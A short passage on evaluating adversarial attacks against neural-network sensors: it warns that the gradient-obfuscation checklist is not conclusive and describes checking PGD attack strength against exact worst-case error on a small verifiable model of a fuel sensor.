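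Passing all these checks doesn't prove that the attack is strong. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues against treating the five signs as a conclusive test, and presents a defence that passes it although its apparent robustness comes mainly from masked gradients.

When a sensor is too large to verify exactly, an engineer can check how well the attack works on a smaller version. The small version should have the same inputs, the same denoiser and the same kind of defence, but only a few dozen hidden units, so that a solver can compute its exact worst-case error. On the fuel sensor, PGD found 96% of the exact worst-case error after standard training and 99% after robust training. If an attack finds only half of the exact error on the small version, engineers have little reason to trust its result on the large one.
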